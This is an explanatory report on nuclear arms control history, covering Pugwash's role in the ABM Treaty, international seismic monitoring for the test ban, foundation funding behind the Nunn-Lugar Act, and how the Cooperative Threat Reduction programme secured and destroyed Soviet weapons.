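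Researchers have traced the ABM case in much more detail. The treaty allowed each side only two sites for missiles that shoot down incoming missiles, and later only one. American scientists had argued for such a limit because a defensive system would prompt the other side to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it, and would make striking first more attractive in a crisis. If each side has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's, the remaining 200 are enough to deter the attack. But if the attacker also has defences that can stop 200 warheads, it may hope to escape retaliation. The same defences would make little difference against all 1,000, so each side then has a reason to strike first.

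Political scientists call the kind of group that developed this argument an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field
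- standards for judging whether a claim is valid
- a common policy enterprise.

In Haas's account, governments turn to such experts when they are uncertain how a complex process works and what their choices will lead to. The experts' interpretation of the problem can change what a government thinks its interests are. If they also gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes part of how those bodies routinely work. Haas accepts that the distribution of power still limits the experts' influence. A study of postwar economic planning in the same journal issue found that experts could agree only on matters removed from the main political fights.

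Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) applied the concept to nuclear arms control. The community he describes was American, not international, and its several factions shared common ground against their intellectual and policy rivals. Economists and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, worked on the vulnerability of bombers and missiles. Physicists reached similar conclusions while advising the White House. Jerome Wiesner, a member of the president's science advisory committee, had been staff director of a major study of American defences. He wrote that the study had convinced him no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union kept matching the American effort.

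In Adler's evolutionary account, the experts developed competing theories, the American government selected one as its basis for negotiation, the idea spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote it into the ABM Treaty. Kraft and colleagues doubt that Pugwash was itself an epistemic community in Haas's sense and find it closer to a non-governmental organisation. In Adler's terms, Pugwash was one of the places where the American community's ideas reached the Soviets.

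In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista investigated what happened on the Soviet side. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, tested each link in his evidence. The best evidence concerns Millionshchikov, who argued for Soviet missile defences at the conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Later that year he was more sympathetic to limits, and two American scientists who had met him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings in between. At a conference in 1967 a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits while a Soviet military official opposed them, and political leaders learned of the disagreement. That December Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller forum that had grown out of Pugwash.

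There is much less evidence about what Soviet leaders thought of the American argument against missile defence. Soviet Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional connections to Leonid Brezhnev, to the prime minister and to the commission that dealt with arms control. But Rani found very little sign that they argued against missile defence to these leaders directly. Soviet secrecy may explain the lack of evidence. The Soviet government did begin to use the American argument in public and in private, but perhaps only to make negotiation easier.

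Rani concludes that there is strong evidence that the meetings changed participants' views and weak evidence that they changed the government's. There is no evidence that the meetings produced the idea, which was American and already developed when it was brought to them, or that the governments used them to exchange information about their plans. Someone who sets up a channel hoping to invent a solution may be taking the wrong lesson from Pugwash. Its best-documented achievement was making an existing argument credible to people who had reason to distrust its source, which took repeated contact outside the conference hall.

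### Measuring together

Scientists needed more than a good argument to get a test ban monitored. In July 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva and discussed a network of 160 to 170 land-based control posts. Console reports that it would have identified 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to examine the other 10 per cent, which the Soviet side put at 20 events a year and the American side at 100. Nobody built the network. Governments kept sending experts to Geneva for occasional meetings, and the experts kept submitting national papers.

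After one such meeting in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Establishment, decided that occasional meetings would never produce a concrete result. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate and a consistent agenda. In July 1976 the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva set up such a group, the Group of Scientific Experts. Its mandate was to specify a monitoring system made up of a global network of seismic stations, a way to send their data, and centres to analyse the results. It did not have to agree on whether to ban tests. Experts from 27 countries attended one or more of the first four sessions. The Soviet Union missed the first session but joined later.

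The Group divided the data into two levels. At Level I each station would routinely report a few measurements for every signal it detected, such as arrival time and amplitude. At Level II it would supply the full recording of an event, only on request. Level I revealed less than full recordings would, and it suited the technology of the 1970s, when stations sent bulletins by telex over the network that weather services used. Most of the events were natural earthquakes, so the members could test nearly the whole system without anyone exploding a bomb or revealing a military secret.

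The experts ran three global tests. The first, in 1984, relied on Level I data. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data as well, and the 1991 test included it, with experimental data centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia. The third test began in January 1995 and tried out a single central data centre instead. Plans for it included 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. By the time governments completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they had a working prototype of its seismic network.

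Ringdal (1996) wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four technologies planned for the treaty, largely because of the Group. He was its scientific secretary, so he had an interest in its reputation, but the Group's tests support his claim. It succeeded partly because governments gave it long mandates and let it choose its own leaders, and because scientific institutions in many countries contributed staff and equipment. Daley takes the Group as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, but calls it an imperfect model because it needed two decades and an established framework for arms control.

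A private organisation obtained measurements much faster. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk, near the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the ground that nobody could verify a ban.

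The seismologists measured background noise and how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which outsiders had until then had to estimate from a distance. The project also showed that the Soviet government would allow foreign instruments into a militarily sensitive region. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the team to switch the instruments off during its explosions, so the stations never verified a test. In 1988 the two governments ran their own joint experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

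The two projects suit different situations. An academy and a private group can act within weeks if one government is willing and the other does not stop them, but they cannot commit either government to anything, and access may end when it becomes inconvenient. An official group is slow and needs consent from all sides, but governments are more likely to adopt a system that their own experts have tested.

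### Did experts change policy or follow it?

Sceptics can make a good case from the timing, because political leaders created the opening each time. Pugwash first met four years after Stalin's death, during Khrushchev's thaw, and Evangelista himself wrote that the thaw provided the "political preconditions" for scientists to talk. An official conference on peaceful nuclear energy had already brought scientists from both blocs to Geneva in 1955. The American seismologists entered Kazakhstan under Mikhail Gorbachev, during a halt in testing that he wanted the world to notice. The Soviet offer of Level II data came in August 1986, the same month the Politburo overruled Marshal Akhromeyev's objections to inspections.

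Experts still have some influence over what governments do with a political opening. In the early 1990s a political decision allowed negotiations on a comprehensive test ban to begin, but it could not have produced two decades of tested procedures. The ABM case is less certain. Rani thinks two explanations are about equally likely. In one, Soviet advisers had already given up on missile defence, so the leaders could accept limits without sacrificing much, whatever the scientists told them. In the other, enough optimism remained for the argument about stability to be crucial. Even then, Soviet leaders might have learned that argument from American officials, who made it before and during the negotiations. On these estimates, the chance that Pugwash was decisive is somewhat below half.

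The benefit would also have been smaller than the treaty's fame suggests. Rani doubts that limiting missile defences did much to slow the arms race, because the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972 and neither side had near-term plans for a system that could stop a full-scale attack. The treaty was probably more valuable as part of the first US–Soviet arms control agreement and for giving both governments a common vocabulary for later ones.

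A different objection is that Soviet participants were not independent. Their government decided who could travel, watched them and, particularly in the early years, hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda. Some Western critics thought Western scientists were unwittingly serving Soviet foreign policy. There are questions about Western participants too, because intelligence gathering played a part in other scientific exchanges of the period.

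State control limited what Soviet scientists could say, but it also gave them an audience. Officials who monitored the meetings for political reliability heard the arguments, and participants whom the state trusted could speak to its leaders. Evangelista calls this a paradox of state strength: outsiders find it hard to reach the leaders of a centralised state, but leaders who are persuaded can act without much opposition. Control had also loosened by the mid-1960s, as the open disagreement of 1967 suggests. According to Peace Magazine, the West influenced the East more than the reverse, which would make it easy for an opponent in Moscow to portray the channel as an American instrument.

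This evidence comes from unusually successful cases. Rani chose Pugwash to find out how much such a channel can achieve at best, rather than what a typical one achieves. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on the experts behind US–Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, describes programmes that showed promise, many of which then faltered. Observers have often blamed high-level politics. A convener should expect most meetings to have no visible effect on policy. Meetings cost little compared with the weapons they concern, so the money may still be well spent, but only if somebody notices when a channel has stopped working.

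### Signs that a channel is failing

- **The same people come every year.** Long service is not a fault in itself. Frode Ringdal was scientific secretary of the Group of Scientific Experts for its whole existence, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. But the Group kept adding countries and experts, including participants from China by 1986. The worrying case is a meeting with no newcomers, especially none who might later hold office.
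- **There is no joint technical output.** At the Geneva meeting of July 1973, delegations from five countries tabled seven papers, each from a single country. A channel in that state needs a shared task, such as a common data format or a small trial, with a date for completion.
- **Nobody in power is listening.** Participants should be able to name the officials they have briefed since the last meeting and a question that came back. If they cannot, the convener should change the invitations before adding another conference.
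- **One side uses it for propaganda.** Warning signs include a sponsor who makes political announcements in the channel's name, final statements that follow one government's line, and a delegation whose members never disagree with one another. Breaking with a sponsor, as Pugwash did with Eaton, is painful but possible. If a government dictates what its whole delegation says, a narrow technical task may be the only useful work left, since other participants can check a measurement without trusting the person who made it.

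## Funding research and people before governments act

Expert channels and the research behind them need funding, usually years before any government has a use for the results. Early funding pays for training specialists, working out measures, and building trust between legislators, scholars and officials of a rival state, at a small fraction of the eventual policy's cost.

The best-documented case is the Carnegie Corporation's work in the 1980s. Its staff set out to reduce the danger of war between two stable superpowers, and the people and ideas they funded proved useful when the Soviet Union collapsed.

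### From a grant programme to an Act of Congress

Carnegie Corporation funded work on nuclear weapons after the Second World War and through the 1960s, then stopped. It dates its return to 1983, when it launched the Avoiding Nuclear War programme. David Hamburg, who had become the corporation's president a year earlier, started the programme with Jane Wales, an arms control specialist who had served in President Jimmy Carter's administration. According to Carnegie Corporation's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012), the grants supported scholarship on nuclear policy and US–Soviet relations, cooperation between specialists in the two countries, and American institutions in the field.

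Much of what happened next is known from participants' recollections and a few later studies, which Soskis (2013) collected and compared in *Nunn-Lugar Report*. Carnegie often shared costs with two other American foundations, the MacArthur Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation. All three supported a group of American and Soviet scientists who developed arms control options for Mikhail Gorbachev, and helped pay for the American seismologists' stations in Kazakhstan. Carnegie and W. Alton Jones paid for a series of Washington dinners where scholars met legislators and officials. Carnegie and MacArthur supported the Aspen Institute's week-long seminars for members of Congress. Between 1984 and 1989, MacArthur also made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, the last worth $5 million over five years.

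With this support, John Steinbruner's group at Brookings formed a consortium with research centres at Harvard and Stanford and with the Carnegie Endowment. A smaller steering group on preventing proliferation met regularly. Its members were Hamburg, Steinbruner, William Perry of Stanford, and the senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar, a Republican.

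In August 1991, shortly after the failed coup in Moscow, Nunn was at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest when another participant invited him to meet Gorbachev. Nunn recalled at a White House forum in 1995 that he kept asking who had controlled the nuclear weapons while Gorbachev was a captive, and got evasive answers. He came home wanting to help the Soviet Union keep control of its arsenal. Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House of Representatives, wanted to send $1 billion of humanitarian aid. They combined the two ideas and added them to the annual defence bill, although neither chamber had voted on them. Polls showed that Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviet Union, the White House gave little support, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew the proposal on 13 November.

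At Harvard, the physicist Ashton Carter and his colleagues used Carnegie money to write *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of control over the Soviet nuclear arsenal. It described the command system in detail, explained how revolution, secession or civil disorder could break it, and recommended a programme of American assistance. Carter later said that at that point nobody in power was listening.

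Hamburg brought them one on 19 November, when Carter briefed Nunn and Lugar, with Perry and Steinbruner present. Three Senate aides, who had been working on a similar scheme, stayed with Carter to draft a bill. Two days later Nunn and Lugar invited sixteen senators from both parties to a working breakfast, where Carter repeated the briefing. He told them that they could not treat the safety of the weapons as a purely technical matter while the society around the weapons was disintegrating. The senators agreed to support the bill, though Carter and Perry recalled that some did so for reasons other than the danger itself. Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the bargaining.

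On 25 November the Senate voted 86–8 for a version that provided $500 million. President George H. W. Bush signed the Act on 12 December. It authorised $400 million for the weapons.

The same network then helped carry out the law. In March 1992 Carnegie subsidised a trip to Russia and Ukraine by Nunn, Lugar, two other senators, Carter, Perry and Hamburg. After the trip, Congress also allowed the money to be spent on housing for displaced officers and on converting arms factories. Perry became secretary of defence in 1994, and Carter ran the programme as one of his assistant secretaries. Laura Holgate, Carter's assistant at Harvard, later became the deputy assistant secretary in charge of it, according to the Department of Defense.

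### The doctrine came afterwards

Carter and colleagues published their essay on cooperative security in October 1992, ten months after the Act became law. They saw the beginnings of a new order in the treaties on strategic, intermediate-range and conventional forces, but pointed out that most of these arrangements applied only to Europe. The consortium published a much longer version in 1994 as *Global Engagement*, the product of six years' work by 34 members. Carnegie Quarterly's *Cooperative Engagement* (1994) sets out its main rules:

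- The only legitimate military aim of a single state is to defend its own territory. Using force abroad requires international consensus.
- States agree on limits to the size, equipment, investment and operations of all their armed forces.
- Each state reports on its own forces, exchanges information and accepts independent checks, so that others can notice a deviation and demand an explanation.
- The rules cover everyone and do not discriminate against weaker states.

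Compliance would depend mainly on consent. Contributors Abram and Antonia Chayes reasoned that the system would have no central authority and would restrict the use of force, so members could not rely on military retaliation against a violator. Members would observe the limits as long as these suited their security and others seemed to be observing them. James Shear, another contributor, thought the full version "far too radical by contemporary standards to be achieved quickly".

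Any effect the grants had on senators in November 1991 did not come through the published doctrine, which appeared in 1992 and mostly has no counterpart in the Act. But Brookings had been developing the idea since the late 1980s, and all three people who wrote the 1992 essay were at the briefing on 19 November.

### How much did the grants cause?

Soskis treats the failed Nunn–Aspin bill as a rough experimental control. Congress would not accept aid in mid-November but voted for it overwhelmingly twelve days later, and senators heard Carter's briefing in between. But Lugar had also brought Republican support, and the new bill concentrated on weapons, while the old one had included humanitarian aid as well.

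Soviet visitors had also been asking for help. Around 24 October Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its warheads safely. In 1999 Lugar suggested that such warnings, more than American research, had led to the Act. Mikhailov's appeal came about three weeks before the first bill failed, so it cannot explain the reversal by itself. The visits also had some connection to the earlier meetings between experts. Andrei Kokoshin, who came to Washington that autumn, had chaired a US–Soviet committee that grew out of the 1978 Pugwash conference.

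Nunn had worried about nuclear security since 1975, when a guard at an American nuclear weapons site in Germany slipped him a note asking him to come to the barracks. There he heard about drug use and demoralisation among the guards. His aide Richard Combs wrote that the Harvard study "reinforced" a conviction Nunn already held. The briefing probably had more effect on the other senators, several of whom had opposed the first bill, and perhaps on Lugar.

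Soskis concludes that the foundations almost certainly brought the law forward. That seems right, but the evidence is weaker than its quantity suggests, because most of it comes from participants and from Carnegie, and their recollections are imprecise. For example, Nunn dated the withdrawal of the first bill to late September, and Carter and Perry dated the Senate vote to 28 November, which was Thanksgiving Day. Soskis could not determine whether Harvard would have produced the study without foundation money, or how much of the study went into the text of the law.

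A funder can still try to estimate the value of such a grant in advance. If a $1 million grant raises the chance of a $400 million programme by 2 percentage points, the expected gain in public spending is 0.02 × $400 million, or $8 million, eight times the cost. The grant breaks even at 0.25 percentage points, and at 0.1 points the expected gain is only $400,000. Nobody can directly observe how much a grant changes the chance. If such programmes passed 20 per cent of the time without a grant and 22 per cent with one, an evaluator would need about 6,500 cases of each kind to detect the difference reliably, and only a handful exist.

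The $8 million is also easy to misread. It measures spending, which is useful only if the programme works. In 1991 Congress provided no new money but let the Pentagon transfer funds from its other programmes, so part of the gain came at their expense. If three foundations supported the same work and each claimed the full effect, they would count it three times. The cost should also include every unsuccessful grant in a portfolio.

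If the grants mainly made governments act sooner, it is more appropriate to count the reduction in risk, rather than public spending, as the benefit. Take again the hypothetical programme that halves the yearly chance of a disastrous nuclear theft from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Starting it a year earlier removes one percentage point of risk. A $1 million grant with a 2 per cent chance of producing that earlier start therefore reduces the chance of a theft by an average of 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. The grant is worth making if such a theft would on average do more than $5 billion of damage, which is plausible if even a small share of thefts ended in an explosion in a city. This calculation still depends on the grant's 2 per cent chance of success, which cannot be observed.

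### Choices for a funder

A foundation can pay for a defined project or give an organisation core support, meaning steady money for its staff and running costs. Projects are easier to compare and to stop. In Carnegie Corporation's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), a consortium of nuclear funders offers project grants of $50,000 to $1 million for up to three years, with overheads capped at 15 per cent. Applicants must name the people they hope to influence and explain how influencing them would lower the risk. The consortium warns that it is unlikely to fund general capacity-building without such an explanation.

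These are sensible protections against waste, but they favour work whose use is already visible. No applicant in 1983 could have said that the study groups would be needed when the Soviet Union broke up. As late as 1988, Hamburg told Gorbachev that the cold war might be over by the turn of the century, and Nunn thought this a little optimistic. However, long support can keep an organisation going after it has run out of ideas. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, complain that few new ideas and people have been entering the nuclear field. A reasonable compromise is core support with periodic review, plus some money held back for urgent studies.

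Research is most useful before anyone has drafted a proposal, and advocacy when legislators are about to vote on one. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger* credits the Ploughshares Fund, an American grant-maker, with helping to win ratification of New START in 2010 through a joint communications strategy, a grassroots campaign and direct lobbying. But a group known for campaigning may find it harder to get the kind of hearing from both parties that Carter got at the breakfast.

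American law also limits what foundations can fund. According to ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), an evaluation of MacArthur's nuclear grants, the foundation could support a project that included lobbying only if its grant was smaller than the project's non-lobbying costs and none of the money was earmarked for lobbying.

Private money can fund research on subjects that a government would rather not be seen studying, such as the collapse of a state with which it is negotiating. Public money is far more plentiful, but it tends to arrive after officials have accepted that there is a problem, and it is not necessarily more dependable. Persbo and Seyle describe how many arms control organisations turned to governments after foundations withdrew, only to see government funding shrink too.

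The number of funders matters as much as their type. One large foundation can make a long commitment and spare its grantees a lot of paperwork. Several smaller ones will disagree about what is worthwhile, which gives an unusual proposal more than one chance. The consortium tries to combine these advantages. Its members all read the same applications, but each chooses what to fund, and none can veto another's grant.

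### MacArthur's exit

The field's main weakness has been its dependence on a few funders. Persbo and Seyle cite a count by Mitchel Wallerstein, then a vice president at MacArthur, who found that the number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Nunn–Lugar Act passed during this decline. Some funders thought that arms control had stalled, and others turned to terrorism and civil wars. Wallerstein also noted that many analysts doubted whether private money had done much to end the cold war. W. Alton Jones and the Ford Foundation left the field in the following decade.

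MacArthur stayed and became one of the largest funders. In 2015 it made nuclear risk one of its "big bets", a small number of programmes with large goals, a time limit and a midpoint review. It aimed to end production worldwide of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium that could be used in weapons, and to eliminate all existing stocks. The foundation hoped for a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the material by 2030. ORS Impact counted 228 grants to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020, worth $100.8 million, or roughly $17.5 million a year.

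ORS Impact found results on a smaller scale. Grantees had kept unofficial talks going while official relations worsened, and their proposals had reached senior congressional staff. They had also contributed to national decisions, including the closure of a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina and funding for research into submarine reactors that do not need weapons-grade uranium. But over the same years the United States left the INF Treaty, the Treaty on Open Skies and the Iran nuclear deal. ORS Impact saw no "clear line of sight" from the grants to a stable system by 2025 unless both the political situation and the strategy changed. It gave three possible reasons without choosing between them: a hostile environment, gaps in the strategy's logic, and data too limited to show the connections.

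MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to stop funding nuclear security work, according to the foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. Its *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* explains that it could not see how to reach its goals within the time it had set, a reason that closely follows the evaluation. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* quotes Valerie Chang, who headed the programme, as saying that the decision was based on the midpoint review. A new president was also reviewing all the foundation's grant-making. To ease its departure, the foundation made 52 final grants worth about $30 million, listed in its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*.

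The evaluation supports changing strategy better than it supports leaving. It measured the grants against the elimination of a class of material that the nuclear powers had no intention of giving up. By a similar test, Carnegie would have closed its own programme in 1988, when nobody could have connected its study groups to a law on dismantling Soviet weapons. But a funder that always accepts this reasoning can never stop funding anything. It needs earlier signs to judge by, such as whether officials use the grantees' work, younger people are joining, and somebody has kept the proposals up to date.

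Figures for the whole field are rough. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, quotes yearly totals from an index of peace and security grants. The totals rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell to $27.2 million in 2021. By these figures, MacArthur supplied roughly a third of the money in the second half of the 2010s. Its departure explains only part of the fall, because the decline began before MacArthur announced it was leaving and totals for the latest years in such an index are often incomplete.

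Carnegie is again central to the remaining funding. It reported planning about $8 million of nuclear grants for 2020. In April 2025 it announced the consortium, with $10.2 million for an initial two years. The other founding members were Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor, and the Global Challenges Foundation has since joined. Persbo and Seyle, who both work for PAX sapiens, welcome the consortium as a chance to reverse the decline. Even if all the money were additional to existing funding, $5.1 million a year would replace less than a third of what MacArthur used to give.

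Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the consortium's first round drew nearly 500 applications. The members judged proposals worth more than $68 million to be promising and awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of that amount. Applications for the second round closed in May 2026, and decisions are due around the end of the year. Longview wants to use some of its money for policy proposals that can sit "on the shelf" until a political opening comes, as the Harvard study did for a few weeks in 1991. New START has expired and no successor is under negotiation, so these proposals may have to wait for years, and somebody will have to pay to keep them current.

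## Paying a former rival to secure and destroy its weapons

The Nunn–Lugar Act allowed the Pentagon to spend money on securing and destroying Soviet weapons, but American engineers needed visas, customs clearance and an agreement on who would pay if something exploded before they could work at a Russian missile base. Both governments were also taking a political risk. Russia Matters (2017), a Harvard website, notes that Washington was about to aid institutions that had aimed weapons at Americans, and Moscow was about to let former enemies into its secret cities.

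### How the money reaches a missile base

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin settled the legal terms at a summit in Washington in June 1992. The *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), usually called the umbrella agreement, covered every later project in Russia. (SSD stood for safe, secure dismantlement.) Its main terms were:

- Russia would not sue the United States or its contractors over damage to Russian property or the death or injury of Russian personnel, except under a contract. Russia would also answer for claims by third parties.
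- Americans working on the projects would pay no Russian taxes or customs duties.
- Russia would not pass the aid to anyone else, or use it for another purpose, without written American consent.
- American officials could examine how Russia used the aid, "if possible" on site, and could inspect the records until three years after the agreement ended.
- The agreement would last seven years. Either side could leave on 90 days' notice, but Russia's obligations on liability, taxes and use would continue.

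The liability protection mattered most to contractors, because damages from one accident with a warhead or a tank of rocket fuel could far exceed the fee for the job. When other countries began to fund similar work in 2002, they asked for the same protection. *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Nikitin and Woolf, 2014), a report for Congress, describes the protection as key to persuading them to join. The terms were also lopsided, since American activities depended on Congress providing the money each year and Russia got no right to inspect anything in the United States.

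Each type of work then needed its own implementing agreement between the Pentagon and a Russian ministry or agency, setting out the activities, their order and the access Americans would have. The chemical weapons agreement, which the two governments circulated at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, also relieved the Pentagon of responsibility if the equipment failed. The Pentagon generally amended these agreements every year to add money.

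Very little of the money went to Russia as cash. The Pentagon hired contractors, many of them American, who delivered equipment or did the work themselves. Early deliveries included armoured blankets to shield warheads in transit, storage containers and safer rail cars. Auditors can check equipment much more easily than they can trace bank transfers. Buying from American companies also gave members of Congress a reason to support the programme, though Russia therefore received less than the headline figures.

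The US Energy Department, which ran a parallel programme to protect nuclear material, improved security at each site in two stages. It first installed hardened doors, better locks and fences, which would immediately make theft harder. Later it added alarms, electronic access control and monitoring systems designed for that site. This order made sense because nobody knew how long the department would have access to the sites.

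Congress imposed a yearly certification as well. The version of the law in the United States Code's *Authority for programs to facilitate cooperative threat reduction* (2004) required the president to certify that each recipient was committed to six things:

1. investing substantially in dismantling its own weapons
2. forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons it destroyed
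3. keeping material from destroyed weapons out of new ones
4. helping the United States to verify the destruction
5. complying with arms control agreements
6. respecting human rights.

The conditions reassured sceptical legislators, but enforcing them meant leaving weapons unguarded or intact because of their owner's conduct in other areas. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration would not certify Russia's compliance with the chemical and biological weapons bans, and new projects stalled. Congress then let the president waive the conditions on national security grounds, and in 2007 it repealed them, as the United States Code's *Cooperative Threat Reduction with States of Former Soviet Union* (2010) records.

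### What the programme destroyed, and what treaties already required

The *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) is the last official count before the umbrella agreement expired. It was published by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that manages CTR, and covers the former Soviet Union and Albania.

| | Stock around 1994 | Removed by 31 May 2013 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
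| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 60% |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 45% |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 74% |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% |
| Declared chemical agent (tonnes) | 39,986 | 4,128 | 10% |

The first row counts deactivated warheads, which their owners have taken off deployed missiles or bombers but which may not have been destroyed. Russia dismantled its warheads in its own plants, where American officials could not watch.

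The total cost is spread over several budgets. Congress appropriated $4.7 billion for the Pentagon's programme between fiscal years 1992 and 2002, and about $6.4 billion for the Energy Department's work on nuclear material between 1993 and 2014. Together these come to about $11 billion, excluding the Pentagon's spending after 2002. Destroying strategic missiles, bombers and submarines was a fairly small part of the cost. Nikitin and Woolf's figures for the four former Soviet nuclear states add up to $2.4 billion by 2014, or roughly $1.4 million for each of the 1,776 missiles and bombers in the table.

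The START Treaty of 1991 already required much of this destruction. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union had about 2,500, so about 900 had to be eliminated with or without outside help. Many of the rest were ageing, and Russia could not afford to replace them all. American money therefore probably did more to make the destruction of Russian missiles faster and safer than to increase the number destroyed.

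The programme deserves more credit for work that no treaty required. START did not require anyone to guard warheads in storage or on trains, and by May 2013 CTR had supported 616 train shipments of warheads and improved security at 24 storage sites. The Energy Department upgraded 39 Russian navy warhead sites and 11 naval fuel sites, which together held about 4,000 warheads and 60 tonnes of material usable in weapons. On its own, the Russian government of the 1990s would very likely have done this work much later, if at all.

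The Chemical Weapons Convention required Russia to destroy its 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons by 2012, and Russia said it lacked the money. The US Cooperative Threat Reduction program spent about $1 billion helping Russia destroy them, most of it on a plant at Shchuch'ye that was meant to destroy some 5,450 tonnes of nerve agent. Contractors began building in 2003 and the plant opened in March 2009, too late to meet the deadline. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, with help from Germany and other donors, and the United States did not finish its own until 2023.

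### Buying the material

A government can also pay to take the dangerous material away. In 1993 officials in Kazakhstan told American diplomats that a metals plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk held some 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium left over from a Soviet programme to make submarine fuel. The uranium was enough for more than 20 bombs, and the plant was poorly protected. In October 1994, in an operation called Project Sapphire, about 30 Americans flew in secretly and spent some six weeks repacking the uranium. Cargo planes took it to the United States in November, and the two governments then announced the operation. Kazakhstan was compensated with cash and aid, usually estimated at about $25 million.

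Project Sapphire had advantages that few later projects shared. All the uranium was in one building, its owner had no use for it, and Russia did not object. Once the uranium had been flown out, the United States did not need to return to check that it was still guarded.

Russia had far more uranium to dispose of. In October 1991 the physicist Thomas Neff proposed that the United States buy it as fuel for power stations. In February 1993 the two governments signed the *Russian-U.S. agreement concerning the disposition of highly enriched uranium*, which covered 500 tonnes over 20 years. Russian plants diluted the uranium before shipping it. Mixing one tonne of uranium enriched to 90 per cent with about 30 tonnes at 1.5 per cent gives roughly 31 tonnes at 4.4 per cent, which is suitable for reactors but would have to be enriched again before it could be used in a bomb. An American company, USEC,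 bought the diluted uranium and resold it to electricity companies.

Russia made the last uranium delivery in late 2013. It had earned about $17 billion for material equivalent to some 20,000 warheads, or around $850,000 a warhead. American electricity users paid most of this through their bills, and for years uranium from Russian weapons supplied about a tenth of American electricity.

In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, and both later settled on turning it into reactor fuel. The Congressional Research Service (2009) listed this among the projects the Energy Department was still helping Russia with. Plutonium fuel costs more to make than ordinary uranium fuel, even if the plutonium itself is free. The estimated cost of building the American fuel plant in South Carolina rose from less than $5 billion to about $17 billion, and the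 government cancelled it in 2018. The United States now preferred to dilute its plutonium and bury it, but Russia objected that someone could recover it later.

Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016. He said Russia would resume it only if the United States lifted sanctions and cut its forces in eastern Europe, conditions unrelated to plutonium. Russia formally withdrew in October 2025.

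Incentives explain much of the difference in how the two deals fared. Leaving the uranium deal would have cost Russia an average of $850 million a year, while leaving the plutonium deal saved it money. Uranium customers also wanted deliveries to continue, but the plutonium deal depended on new public money every year in both countries. Russian officials had never regarded plutonium as waste, since they hoped to use it in a new generation of reactors.

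The uranium deal was profitable but still needed government help. Congress privatised USEC, which then had shareholders to satisfy and argued with Russia over prices. In 1998 a dispute about payment for the natural uranium in the fuel threatened deliveries, and Congress provided $325 million to settle it. Timing also limits the comparison with plutonium. The uranium deliveries ended a few months before Russia seized Crimea, so nobody knows whether the profits would have kept them going through the sanctions that followed.

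### A plant for fuel that had gone

The programme's best-known waste of money was its effort to dispose of Russian missile fuel. Russia had to drain its liquid-fuelled missiles before scrapping them, and the fuel, known in Russia as heptyl, is highly toxic. Russia asked for help with 30,000 tonnes of it and 123,000 tonnes of oxidiser, the chemical that makes it burn. The first plan was to incinerate everything, but the Pentagon later decided to convert it into commercial products. The Moscow Times' *Peanut Butter Process To Defuse Toxic Fuel* reported that the American contractor, Thiokol, would use a chemical procedure also used to make peanut butter.

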